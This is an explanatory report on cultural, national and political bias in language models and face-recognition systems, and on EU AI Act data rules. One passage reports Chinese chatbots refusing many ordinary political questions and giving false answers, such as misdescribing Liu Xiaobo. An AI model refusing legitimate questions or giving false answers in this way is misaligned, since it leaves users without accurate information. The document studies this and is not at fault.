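Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated this test with 12 models from several companies. Two refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten, including four from Chinese developers, all landed in the self-expression half. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest of them, was at 1.28, much nearer the middle than GPT-4o at 3.66. Most of the others were small models from 2024.

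Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, instead asked four newer models to estimate how the people of 40 named countries would answer. Three of the four still placed countries too far towards self-expression, while Gemini 3.6 Flash showed no such error. The lean was small when the models were told which country to describe. The average error in that direction was 0.118 for Qwen3.6-Plus, 0.085 for GPT-5.5 and 0.043 for Claude Opus 4.8, on a map where the average country lies 0.40 from the centre.

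### Randomness or representation?

The main objection to all these studies is that a model may not have stable opinions to measure. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 survey questions to five leading models. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. These changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

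The researchers also had models judge pairs of job application letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking a model to explain its reasoning before judging shifted its preference between long-term and short-term values by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1. Preferences also depended on whether the prompt cast the model as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach.

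Mazeika and colleagues claimed that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. Khan and colleagues retested this and found that the model ranked the countries when it had to choose, but picked a neutral option every time one was offered. The result depends heavily on the format, but choosing the neutral option doesn't prove that the model has no preference. Similarly, models that answer "unknown" on the BBQ bias test can still write stereotyped stories.

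Nguyen and Ahmad put a number on the instability. For each model and question, they computed

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between repeats + variation between wordings) ÷ variation between models

The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 combinations, or 42%. Changing the tone of the prompt from neutral to friendly or combative moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, which is more than the distance between GPT-4o and many countries. Qwen2.5-3B moved by only 0.11 units.

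These results cast serious doubt on claims that one model is more Finnish and another more Dutch. They cast less doubt on the finding that the models share a Western lean. The signal in the ratio is the difference between models, so if every model leaned equally far towards the West, the signal would be zero and the ratio infinite. Random noise would scatter models in all directions, but all ten landed in the same half of the map. Khan and colleagues say that their work does not make such evaluations fundamentally invalid.

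Better methods can remove some of the noise. Daryani and colleagues asked models to estimate what percentage of people would choose each option, and averaged ten such estimates. They cite Liu and colleagues, who found that estimates from reworded prompts had correlations above 0.96 with the originals. The correlation could be this high even if rewording shifted all the estimates in one direction. Asking for percentages also measures what a model predicts about people, which may differ from what it recommends to them.

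### From survey answers to ordinary writing

People rarely ask chatbots to fill in questionnaires. Tao and colleagues warn that a model's answers to opinion surveys may not predict how it behaves in everyday use, even though people's answers to these surveys correlate with their behaviour.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, provide the best evidence on whose values language models express. They wrote 60 everyday requests, such as for travel tips or help with writing, and prepared answers that reflected opposite values and one that was balanced. About 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose the answers they preferred. The researchers then had 21 models answer the same requests freely in English, and GPT-4o judged which values each answer reflected.

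People in every country differed widely, but almost all the models' answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values. Only 41% of people's preference scores fell within the models' range. The models' answers leaned less strongly in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models shifted towards traditional and survival values. GPT-4o's judgements matched the researchers' labels 80% to 91% of the time, so individual scores are approximate.

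The surveys found a lean in the same direction, so survey answers seem to be a fair guide to how free writing leans on average. They are a poorer guide to a particular model. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) cites evidence that multiple-choice tests make models look less aligned with other cultures than open questions do. None of these studies followed people who took a model's advice, for example on a marriage or a quarrel with a parent.

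### Web text or raters?

The lean could come from pretraining text or from post-training. In post-training, human raters compare a model's answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Durmus and colleagues tested a model whose raters were mainly North American, but the amount of training on their ratings had no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled.

In principle, a narrow majority of raters can have a large effect. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the standard formula for the ideal result of this training, which for two possible answers becomes

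new odds = old odds × e<sup>*β* × reward gap</sup>

Here *β* is the strength of the training. Suppose a model initially gives a religious and a secular answer equally often, and 55% of raters prefer the secular one. In the usual model of preferences, the gap in reward between the two answers is the logarithm of 55 ÷ 45, or 0.20. With *β* = 10, the odds of the secular answer become e<sup>2</sup>, or about 7.4 to 1, so the model gives it 88% of the time. This is bias amplification, because only 55% of the raters in the training data preferred that answer.

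Comparing a model before and after post-training helps separate the causes. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) makes this comparison with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Tulu 3, a chatbot built on it in stages. Each prompt described a real survey respondent in about 60 words, including age, country, religion and general outlook, and the model predicted that person's answer. Ziaei divided the spread (standard deviation) of the predictions by the spread of the real answers, so the ideal ratio is 1.

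| Stage | Exact answers (%) | Spread, five Western countries | Spread, seven other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 50.3 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After training on example answers | 51.2 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After training on preferences | 49.7 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 50.6 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Preference-trained version, further trained on survey data | 57.9 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

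The pretrained model varied its answers too much, but equally for both groups of countries. The gap between them appeared in the first stage of post-training, when the model learned from example answers, before any training on preferences. Some of the pretrained model's variety may have been guesswork, since always giving the most common answer to each question would have been right 52.6% of the time. Its predictions still matched the real distribution of answers slightly better than those of any other model in the study.

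In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) also found that the first stage matters most. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on two sets of example answers and tracked the positions the models took in free text on topics such as immigration. One small Llama model became 38 percentage points more likely to give a neutral answer about immigration after training on WildChat, a collection of conversations with GPT-3.5. Most of this change came in the first tenth of training. The same model became more supportive of immigration after training on the other set. Some of a model's apparent values may therefore come from an older chatbot whose answers it copied.

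Preference training usually changed the models' values less. The preferred and rejected answers in a standard dataset mostly expressed the same values, so raters had little chance to influence the models' values. There were exceptions, such as one training method that raised support on climate change by 27 points. When Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset in which the two answers expressed different values, preference training did change the model's values.

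Other comparisons show mixed effects. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) found that preference training created disparities between English dialects and between opinions from different countries, but improved performance in several languages. *Whose Norms?* (2026) looked at how models weigh cultural norms against personal preferences, and found that instruction training moved Llama towards preferences but DeepSeek and Mistral towards norms.

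A model probably learns most of its associations with each country during pretraining, while post-training determines which views it expresses by default and how much they vary. Raters are only part of post-training, and their influence depends on who wrote the example answers and which choices the raters saw.

### Asking for a country's view

The simplest remedy is cultural prompting, in which the user tells a model to answer as a person from a named country would. Tao and colleagues found that this brought GPT-4o's answers closer to the survey results for 71% of countries and reduced the average distance from 2.42 to 1.57. For Jordan, the distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36. But for Finland, which GPT-4o had matched almost perfectly by default, it rose from 0.20 to 2.43, and for Taiwan it rose from 2.40 to 3.94.

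Newer models do better. In the study by Daryani and colleagues, naming the country reduced the average distance from 0.49–0.62 to 0.15–0.24. Four of the five largest errors were for Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. The models' answers were also out of date, matching surveys on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one. Naming the year did not fix this.

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) reports smaller gains on 101 questions. GPT-5.4's average distance from a country's answers fell by 2% when the model was told that the user came from there, by 9% when it was asked to answer as a person from there, and by 21% when it was asked to predict what such a person would say. Claude Sonnet 4.6's distance fell by about 6% in all three cases. The prompts worked best on questions about religion, gender roles and work,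 and worst on questions about trust in institutions and democracy.

The two studies differ partly in how they measured distance. Wedgwood and colleagues compared a single answer with the answers of a whole population. If a country is split evenly between yes and no, either answer is 50 points off, so even a perfect model would show a gap. Daryani and colleagues asked for percentages and combined ten questions into a position on the map, where errors on different questions can cancel out.

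Naming a country is a more reliable way to make a model reflect that country's opinions than asking in its language. When Durmus and colleagues asked questions in Russian, the answers stayed closer to American opinion than to Russian. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that language can steer models strongly towards a country's opinions. But in later tests by Wedgwood and colleagues, changing only the language moved the answers of three of the four models slightly away from the opinions of the people who speak it.

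Cultural prompting can also produce caricatures, moving a model's answers in the direction expected for a country but much too far. About 31% of Russians say that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, the same share as in the United States. When Durmus and colleagues asked how a Russian would answer, the model gave that option a probability of 73.9% and generated an explanation that Russians hold conservative views.

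Post-training may make this remedy less effective. Dierking and colleagues trained three models to favour one side of a cultural divide, such as individualism over collectivism. The models soon chose that side on almost every new question, and with more training they became less able to take the other side when instructed to. Mostly, they failed to identify which answer matched the instruction. Cases where they identified it but did not give it were rare. Brief training in identifying the matching answer restored much of the lost ability without removing the new default. Commercial models learn from far more varied data, so the effect on them is probably weaker.

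### Training on survey answers

A developer can instead fine-tune a model on the surveys. The last row of the table above shows the result for Tulu 3. The share of exact answers rose from 49.7% to 57.9%, but the spread of its answers outside the West fell from 0.49 to 0.33. For Nigeria the spread was 0.11, so the model gave nearly all Nigerians the same answer to a given question.

This happens because people with the same description often disagree. As with the unclear photographs of cooks, a model that always chooses the most likely answer is right more often than one that matches the real mix of answers. In Ziaei's data, predicting each country's most common answer to each question would score 63.2%, higher than any of the models, but with no variety within a country. Raising the temperature barely helped. Sending 5% of the questions to a different model that had not learned from the surveys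 raised Nigeria's spread from 0.13 to 0.36 on a held-out set.

Gains in accuracy from training on survey data may not reflect a better understanding of culture. *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) reports that training on the World Values Survey improved a pretrained Llama model on other cultural tasks but made the instruction-trained version worse. Much of the benefit came from the model learning to give answers in a valid format.

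### Raters from more countries

Developers can also collect preferences from a wider range of people. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) recruited 1,500 people from many countries, including representative samples from the United Kingdom and the United States, to rate conversations with language models about controversial subjects. It links each rating to the rater's profile, so developers can see where groups disagree.

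Even a varied group of raters cannot express a preference for an answer they never see. For example, some people struggling with a loss would like comfort that draws on their faith, but their ratings cannot show this if all of a chatbot's suggested replies are secular. Zhang and colleagues found that when models produced four answers in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included an answer reflecting traditional values and only 30% included one reflecting survival values. Four common training methods failed to learn these preferences well even from the PRISM dataset, whose answers came from 21 models.

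To solve this, the researchers asked one model for four answers at once that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival answer to 53%. All the training methods then learned these preferences much better. The researchers used this approach to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the five countries they had surveyed.

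This seems the most promising remedy because it changes what a model can learn about people's preferences in ordinary conversations. Its coverage is still narrow, with no African country and only India from Asia. The range of the four answers also depends on the model that writes them, so views that seldom appear in its output may still be missing.

### Should a model match the local majority?

All these remedies treat closeness to a country's opinions as good, but one question in the World Values Survey shows why people might disagree. Respondents rate how justifiable it is for a man to beat his wife, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The average answer was 3.44 in Kenya, 2.31 in Bangladesh and 2.23 in Nigeria. Both GPT-4o and the version of Tulu 3 trained on survey data predicted 1 for every respondent in every country. Ziaei counts this as a complete failure to reproduce people's views, but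 most people would want a chatbot to give that answer if a user asked for advice.

One argument for matching local opinion is that otherwise a few companies, most of them American, choose which of the world's beliefs count as prejudices. Much of the models' Western lean also concerns matters on which people can reasonably differ, such as the place of religion in daily life or how much weight to give parents' wishes. A model that leaves out unpleasant opinions can also mislead its users. For example, someone planning a campaign against domestic violence in Kenya needs to know how many people there excuse it and why.

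The case against matching a model's answers to national opinion is that the majority does not represent everyone in a country. A Kenyan woman who asks a chatbot about her violent husband gains nothing from an answer adjusted to the national average. In India, matching majority opinion could bring caste prejudice into advice to Dalits. Opinions also change, and a model fitted to an old survey could defend a view that many people have since abandoned. Self-expression values include tolerance of homosexuality and support for gender equality, so removing a model's lean towards these values would make it less supportive of both.

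One compromise is to follow local opinion only within the limits of human rights. *Should LLMs Be WEIRD?*, by Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, assesses five models separately on closeness to Western values and on conflict with human rights principles, which makes it possible to check whether a model that becomes less Western also becomes more willing to deny people their rights. The compromise still requires someone to interpret those rights, and governments and religious groups disagree about what they require, especially on abortion and sexuality.

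The values a model should express also depend on the task. When a user asks a model to predict what people in a country think, it should report their views accurately, including their disagreements and prejudices. When a user asks for advice, local custom seems a reasonable starting point on questions such as how to plan a funeral, but not on whether a husband may hit his wife. Many requests fall between prediction and advice, such as a request for a speech to a village meeting about girls' schooling. In those cases, a model could describe the local disagreement and ask what the user wants to say.

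## Systems built on another country's data: face recognition and national language models

If narrow training data cause bias, a system built in another country on different data should make different mistakes. Researchers can test this because developers in China, Europe, India and the Arab world have built their own face recognition programs and language models.

The evidence partly supports the prediction that systems built on another country's data will have different biases. Some face recognition programs from China avoid the errors on East Asian faces that are common in programs from elsewhere, and Chinese language models treat Chinese politics very differently than American models do. But models from different countries give similar answers to many other questions, and a developer's country is a weak indicator of where its training data comes from. Models built for one country or region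 favour different political figures than other models do, but there is little sign so far that they reduce stereotypes.

### Thirteen algorithms, two groups of faces

A face recognition program turns each photograph into a list of numbers and compares two lists to get a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the program treats the photographs as showing the same person. A false match occurs when photographs of two different people reach the threshold, and a false non-match when two photographs of one person fall short of it. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches.

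People tend to recognise faces of their own race more accurately, probably because they have seen more of them. Phillips, Jiang and colleagues (2011), in *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms*, tested whether programs have the same weakness. They took algorithms from a US government test held in 2006. Five came from China, Japan and South Korea, and eight from France, Germany and the United States. The researchers merged each group into one algorithm by putting the scores on a common scale and adding them up:

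combined score = Σ (score − median score) ÷ typical distance from the median

The first experiment used every available pair of photographs of people aged 18 to 35, about 205,000 East Asian pairs and 3.4 million white pairs. One photograph in each pair was taken in studio lighting and the other in ordinary lighting, such as in a corridor. At the strict settings typical of security systems, the East Asian algorithm was more accurate on East Asian faces and the Western algorithm on white faces.

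These pairs could differ in sex and age as well as identity, so the second experiment used 40 pairs from each group that were matched on sex and age. It also measured accuracy across all thresholds, not only strict ones. Both algorithms did better on white faces, but the advantage was far larger for the Western algorithm. Of the 26 students who judged the same pairs, the white students did much better on white faces and the East Asian students did slightly better on East Asian faces. The students' accuracy depended less on the race of the faces than the algorithms' did.

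Phillips and colleagues did not know which photographs any of the algorithms had been trained on. All the developers had taken part in an earlier competition whose photographs were 70% white and 22% East Asian, and they had probably all used those photographs for training. If the East Asian developers also added photographs from their own countries, their algorithms would have been trained on many faces from both groups, while the Western algorithms would have been trained mainly on white faces. This explanation is a guess, but it would fit the results of the second experiment.

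### False matches in 24 countries

A much larger test followed at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on photographs held by the US government. To compare countries, they had 126 of the algorithms compare photographs of immigration applicants born in 24 countries. Every pair showed two different people, so every match was an error:

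false match rate = pairs that reach the threshold ÷ all pairs of different people

They set each algorithm's threshold so that this rate was 3 in 100,000 for white men in American police photographs, then kept the threshold fixed, as most real systems do. Phillips and colleagues had instead plotted accuracy against the error rate within each group, which can hide how a single threshold produces far more false matches in one group than in another.

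When comparing photographs of two different people of the same sex and country of birth, one algorithm had a false match rate of 0.000046 for Polish faces and 0.0024 for Vietnamese ones, about fifty times as high. If the police searched for someone in a database of 10,000 other people of the same sex and country of birth, and the program simply repeated the one-to-one comparison, it would return on average 0.46 wrong people in a Polish database and 24 in a Vietnamese one. A false match can lead to a false accusation in a police search, and it lets a stranger in when the program controls a phone or a door lock.

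Across most algorithms, false matches were rarest for people born in Eastern Europe and most common for those born in East Africa, West Africa and East Asia. False match rates often differed by a factor of 10 to 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. Poor photography is unlikely to explain the false matches, since the application photographs were high quality.

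Some algorithms from China did not have the raised false match rate for East Asian faces. The table compares one of them, from the Shanghai company Yitu, with Grother and colleagues' main example, from Imperial College London. It shows false matches per 100,000 comparisons between men aged 35 to 50 born in the same country, converted from the logarithms in the original charts.

| Country of birth | Imperial College | Yitu |
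|---|---|---|
| Poland | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| China | 102 | 3.0 |
| Japan | 89 | 14 |
| Vietnam | 148 | 11 |
| India | 26 | 4.5 |
| Nigeria | 47 | 11 |
| Somalia | 676 | 251 |

The two algorithms falsely matched different Polish men at the same rate, but the one from Imperial College falsely matched different Chinese men about 34 times as often as Yitu's did. Grother and colleagues conclude that a high false match rate for East Asians is not inevitable. If East Asian faces were simply harder to tell apart, both algorithms should have produced many false matches among Chinese men.

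### Why the developer's country is only a stand-in

Training data are the obvious explanation. Yitu said in 2017 that it had trained on about a billion photographs of Chinese nationals, though it isn't publicly known whether it also used photographs of other people. Algorithms from several other Chinese developers, including Megvii, Hikvision and Dahua, also had much lower false match rates for East Asian faces than usual.

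But SenseTime, Deepglint and Alphaface are Chinese too, and their algorithms had the usual raised rates across East Asia. The developer's country alone therefore does not determine these rates. A company may do its research abroad, buy photographs from elsewhere or train on widely used public collections, which in 2019 probably still contained mostly white faces.

South Asia is another exception, because the few algorithms that Grother and colleagues understood to come from India and Bangladesh did not reach the target rate for South Asian faces. The algorithm from Yitu, a Chinese company, came close for Indian men. A large and varied training set from another country may help more than a small local one, although the test cannot show how much data any of these developers had.

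Training on local data doesn't easily explain Yitu's results for Africa either. Its false match rate for Nigerian men was about a quarter of the Imperial College algorithm's, and it is hard to see why training on a billion Chinese faces would help a program tell Nigerians apart. Yitu may have also used African photographs, or its algorithm may have been better at detecting small differences between faces in general. In the second case, some of its advantage on Chinese faces would also come from better engineering.

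Some developers outside China removed the differences by other means. Grother and colleagues could detect no difference between groups in false matches when searching large databases with algorithms from a few developers, including Idemia in France, Toshiba in Japan and Aware in the United States. The researchers suggest reducing such differences with more diverse training data, higher thresholds, better training methods, or a combination of face and iris recognition.

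NIST did not train the algorithms or investigate why their error rates differed. A stronger test would train one algorithm on several mixtures of faces and keep everything else the same, as the Google DeepMind researchers did with English and worldwide captions. Without such a test, the face results are good evidence that something about where and how a developer works affects its errors, but weaker evidence that the nationality of the photographs is the cause.

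### What NIST publishes now

In 2019, Grother and colleagues noted that developers in NIST's tests had mainly tried to reduce false non-matches. They planned to report results in a way that would push developers towards equal false match rates across groups. NIST now does this in its public *FRTE Demographics* tables, dated March 2025, which give each algorithm's false match rates for East Asia, South Asia and East Africa as multiples of its rate for Eastern Europe.

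An airport or police force can therefore look up the algorithm it plans to buy instead of guessing from where the company is based. It should also check the error rates themselves, because an algorithm with equal rates for every group would have a ratio of 1 even if those rates were high. The table also gives the best and worst rates for any group. For searches of large databases, NIST also reports false alarms by sex and region of birth.

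The 2019 study left the causes of the differences open, but NIST now lists under-representation in the training images as one possible cause of unequal false match rates. NIST attributes false matches mainly to similar facial anatomy, and an algorithm trained on few faces from a region may well be worse at telling apart people who look alike. Algorithms have improved since 2019, so the figures for Yitu and Imperial College are useful for understanding causes but not for judging products in 2026.

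### Nineteen models describe politicians

In face recognition, a false match is an error by any standard, but there is no agreed correct opinion of a politician. Comparing language models from different countries can therefore show whether they differ, but not which is right.

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked 19 models about 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, testing each model only in the languages it supports. They began with a neutral prompt, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden". In a new conversation, they then showed the model its own answer and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. This method is closer to everyday use than a questionnaire, but it relies on each model to rate its own text,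 and those ratings could be biased too.

The researchers labelled the figures with 61 tags, such as support for the European Union or for nationalisation, and averaged each model's ratings for every tag. The largest pattern, which accounted for 54.7% of the variation, was a spectrum from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. Answers in English, French and Spanish were closer to the progressive end, and answers in Arabic, Chinese and Russian were closer to the conservative end.

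Models from different regions differed in roughly the same way as answers in those regions' main languages. Western models were relatively favourable to figures associated with equality, minority groups and human rights, while models from Arab countries were relatively unfavourable to them. Russian models favoured figures who supported Russia or the Soviet Union. The contrast was sharpest when models answered in their own region's main language. American models answering in English were much more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese, which were more favourable to most Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

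The regional averages partly reflect language, because models from different regions did not all answer in the same languages. Models from the same country also differed. Among the American models, Google's Gemini was markedly more favourable to progressive figures than xAI's Grok, and among the Chinese ones, Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to the United States and Europe than the model from Baidu, which mainly serves the Chinese market. The study has since appeared in the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence* (Dolan, 2026, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*), but the models all date from 2024 or earlier.

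### The same models on Swiss policy

A Swiss test found no such divide. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models from the United States, China, France, Canada and Israel a questionnaire that Swiss voters use to find candidates who share their views. It asks about policies such as a national minimum wage. Barmettler compared the models' answers with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament. All the models were in one narrow region left of the parliament's centre, and their country of origin did not predict their position. On average, leading models from different developers agreed with one another more than politicians from the same party did.

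Barmettler then gave leading models the official booklets for 48 real referendums and asked them to vote. Most now agreed most closely with parties of the centre rather than the left, so the questionnaire is a poor guide to how a model would judge an actual proposal. Some models also changed their votes depending on the language. GPT-5.4 voted the same way in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 98% of the referendums, but Mistral's model did so on only 50%.

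The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because they asked about different subjects. Buyl and colleagues asked about world politics, including many people whom the Chinese government praises or persecutes. Barmettler asked about Swiss issues such as the minimum wage, on which China's government has no official line and a Chinese developer has little reason to train a model to take one. Barmettler also put the whole questionnaire in German, which removed the effect of language. The lack of a significant difference does not prove that there is none, but a divide like the one over Hong Kong's politicians would have been hard to miss.

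Models from different countries were also more alike than different in tests of stereotypes and social values. In the StereoTales experiment, the companies whose models wrote the most and the fewest harmful associations did not split by country. On the map of survey values, the Chinese models leaned towards self-expression, as the others did. Chinese and American chatbots seem to differ mainly on subjects that matter to the Chinese state.

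### Text, post-training and law

Such a difference could arise because Chinese models learn from different text, because their developers train them to answer differently, or because the law requires it. Buyl and colleagues did not try to separate these causes, but other comparisons hold some of them constant.

The effect of training text is easiest to see in American models, because China's chatbot rules were not written for them. According to *State media control influences large language models* (2026), published in *Nature*, commercial models give more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders when asked in Chinese than when asked the same questions in English. Osmonbekov (2026), in *'Multi-part case study on China's media' finds that AI models can't hallucinate...*, reports this for GPT-4o and Claude Opus. This is probably because much of the Chinese text online comes from,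 or repeats, state-coordinated media. If so, a government can influence a foreign company's model without regulating it, by filling the web with its own account.

Post-training can also shift a model towards favouring its developer's country. Some developers publish both the pretrained version of a model and the finished chatbot, which share the same pretraining text. In forced choices between countries, the chatbot favoured the developer's own country or region more than the pretrained version did in six of seven such pairs. The pretrained version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was neutral about China, and post-training multiplied the odds of an answer favouring China by about 18. The French model Mistral favoured France only when the prompt was in French. A home bias can therefore arise where no censorship law requires one, and whether it appears can depend on the language of the prompt.

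China's rules are unusually explicit. Measures that took effect in August 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid, among other things, content that harms the nation's image. Companies must pass a security assessment and register before offering a service to the public. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

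Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, tested whether such rules affect answers. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. Some of the Chinese models' answers were false. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

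Differences in Chinese and English training text can't account for most of this gap. The same model refused less often when answering in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. Weaker technology or different customers are also poor explanations, because the gap shrank on 30 less sensitive questions. ChatGLM, which had by far the lowest refusal rate of the four, was the only one released before the rules took effect.

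One early model is weak evidence about timing, and Pan and Xu caution that their study does not prove the rules caused the refusals. The pattern still fits legal pressure better than the alternatives. Most of the models date from 2023, so the exact rates are a poor guide to Chinese chatbots in late 2026.

However, law acts through the other stages of development by giving companies a reason to change them. The Chinese rules cover the lawfulness of training data and require companies to prevent illegal content by screening and retraining their models. Pan and Xu cite an official report that Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources during an enforcement campaign in 2025. Long-standing censorship has also removed reports of protests from the Chinese web, so a developer who ignored the rules would still have little Chinese text on the subject. More Chinese text would not fill that gap,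 though text in other languages might.

### National and regional models as a remedy

Governments, universities and companies in many places have built language models, partly to avoid the assumptions in American ones. Swiss public institutions trained Apertus, released in 2025, from scratch, so they chose all its pretraining text. Latam-GPT, a Latin American project led from Chile, instead trained Meta's Llama further on regional text. Singapore's SEA-LION project trained its first models from scratch but built later versions on Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen.

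Training an existing model further costs far less than training one from scratch, but the new model starts with the old one's associations. A developer in Singapore who builds on the finished Qwen chatbot may also inherit a preference for China that the pretrained version lacks. The pretrained version is safer for this purpose but takes more work, because the developer must supply all the example answers and preferences, ideally without copying them from an American chatbot.

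Buyl and colleagues' study includes several models of this kind, among them Teuken, which the German-led OpenGPT-X project designed to reflect European values better than models centred on English. When asked in French and Spanish, Teuken stood out from all the other models, well towards the progressive end of the scale. Local design choices can evidently shift even a small model's position on that scale. But the study compared models only with one another, so it doesn't show whether Teuken came closer to what Europeans think. Many Europeans vote for conservative nationalists, and a model at the progressive extreme probably doesn't represent their views.

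Two models made for Arabic speakers, Jais from the United Arab Emirates and Silma from Saudi Arabia, were at the opposite extreme. Silma is built on Google's Gemma, while Google's own chatbot, Gemini, was among the models furthest towards the progressive end. Gemma and Gemini are different models, and Silma's position partly reflects the Arabic prompts. Even so, building on a foreign model does not seem to determine the new model's politics.

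Silma's answers may seem more familiar than Gemini's to a user in Riyadh, but they may be no improvement for a member of a religious minority there. Silma and Jais gave relatively unfavourable ratings to political figures who championed minority groups and human rights. This looks more like replacing one region's assumptions with another's than removing bias, although ratings of politicians are only indirect evidence of how a model treats ordinary members of a group.

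These ratings also do not measure stereotypes. Teuken's ratings of European politicians do not show what it would write about a Roma family, or Jais's ratings of Arab politicians how it would describe a Bangladeshi builder in Dubai. The Indian matchmaking study offers more direct evidence. BharatGPT followed the same caste hierarchy as the foreign models, even though an Indian developer is better placed to notice caste bias than one in California.

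The benefit of local data is clearer for tasks with right and wrong answers. Photographs from the region probably helped several Chinese face recognition programs, just as commissioned pictures improved the recognition of household objects. A Southeast Asian model trained on more Thai or Javanese text should make fewer mistakes in those languages and answer questions about local food, law and festivals more accurately. But a model can also learn local prejudices from the added text, as with caste.

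Being close to users did not help the South Asian developers reach the target rate for South Asian faces. This suggests a second limit for language projects, since being close to users will not help them much if the text they need does not exist. A national corpus supplemented with Common Crawl, like the Dutch one, takes on some of the worldwide web's imbalance.

Buyl and colleagues argue for models with varied outlooks instead of neutrality, which they consider impossible to define. They suggest that governments could support home-grown models and prevent a few companies from dominating, so that people can choose among different outlooks. The main difficulty is that having many models does not guarantee this variety. China has hundreds of registered services, all subject to the same rules on political content. A small country may have only one national model, and whoever funds it will strongly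 influence what it presents as normal.

Regional models built on foreign ones would at least allow a good experiment, because researchers could compare the original model with the adapted one. They could give both the same story prompts in the same language and count the stereotypes in each model's stories. People from the region's minorities, as well as its majority, would need to choose which groups to study and judge the results. If the adapted model's stories contained fewer stereotypes about foreigners but more about local minorities, its developers would know that their data had replaced one bias with another.

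## European law on data that fit the place of use

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require makers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as medical software and tools for choosing job applicants, to use data suited to the place where people use those systems. Makers will also have to examine their data for bias. Neither duty applies before December 2027, and most general chatbots will be exempt from both.

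The two duties deal with different problems. Data from the place of use can narrow a performance gap, but they can also introduce local prejudices into the system.

### What Article 10 requires

Both duties come from one article of the Act. The European Commission's *Article 10* applies them to the data developers use to train a model, the validation data they use to adjust it and the data they use to test it.

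Under Article 10(2), developers must track where their data came from, how people labelled them and what the data are supposed to measure. They must look for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and take steps against them. The article gives special weight to systems whose outputs influence later inputs, as happens when a model's labels become training data. Developers must also identify gaps in the data and work out how to fill them.

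Article 10(3) of the EU AI Act requires data to be "sufficiently representative", particularly of the people on whom the system will be used. A combination of datasets can meet this standard, so a developer can add European data to an American collection instead of building a new one.

Under Article 10(4), data must take into account what is particular to the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of use, as far as the system's purpose requires. The data need not all come from Europe. A program that finds broken bones may need little that is specific to Europe, while one that ranks job applicants will need to handle European school certificates.

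*Recital 67* in the Act's preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu) describes biases in data as inclined to grow gradually and so "perpetuate and amplify existing discrimination". This can happen, but the feedback experiments by Taori and Hashimoto suggest that it is not inevitable.

The European Commission's *Article 42* states in paragraph 1 that a system is presumed to meet Article 10(4) if its developer trained and tested it on data reflecting the setting of use. A developer that trained a system on American data and tested it on European data would not qualify for the presumption, but could still try to show compliance in another way. *Recital 122*, the official explanation as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that developers may also rely on technical standards.

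The presumption does not cover the duties to examine data for bias or to make them representative. It also nearly repeats Article 10(4), since a developer must still show that the data reflect the setting in which the system will be used.

### Permission to use sensitive data

To find out whether a system works less well for an ethnic minority, a developer needs to know which people in the test data belong to it. EU data protection law restricts the use of such information, along with data on religion, health and sexual orientation.

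The AI Act makes an exception that lets developers use sensitive data to find and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved this exception from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a. Developers may use sensitive data only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must protect the data with measures such as pseudonyms, control who can see them, and not pass them to anyone else. They must also record why they needed the data and delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

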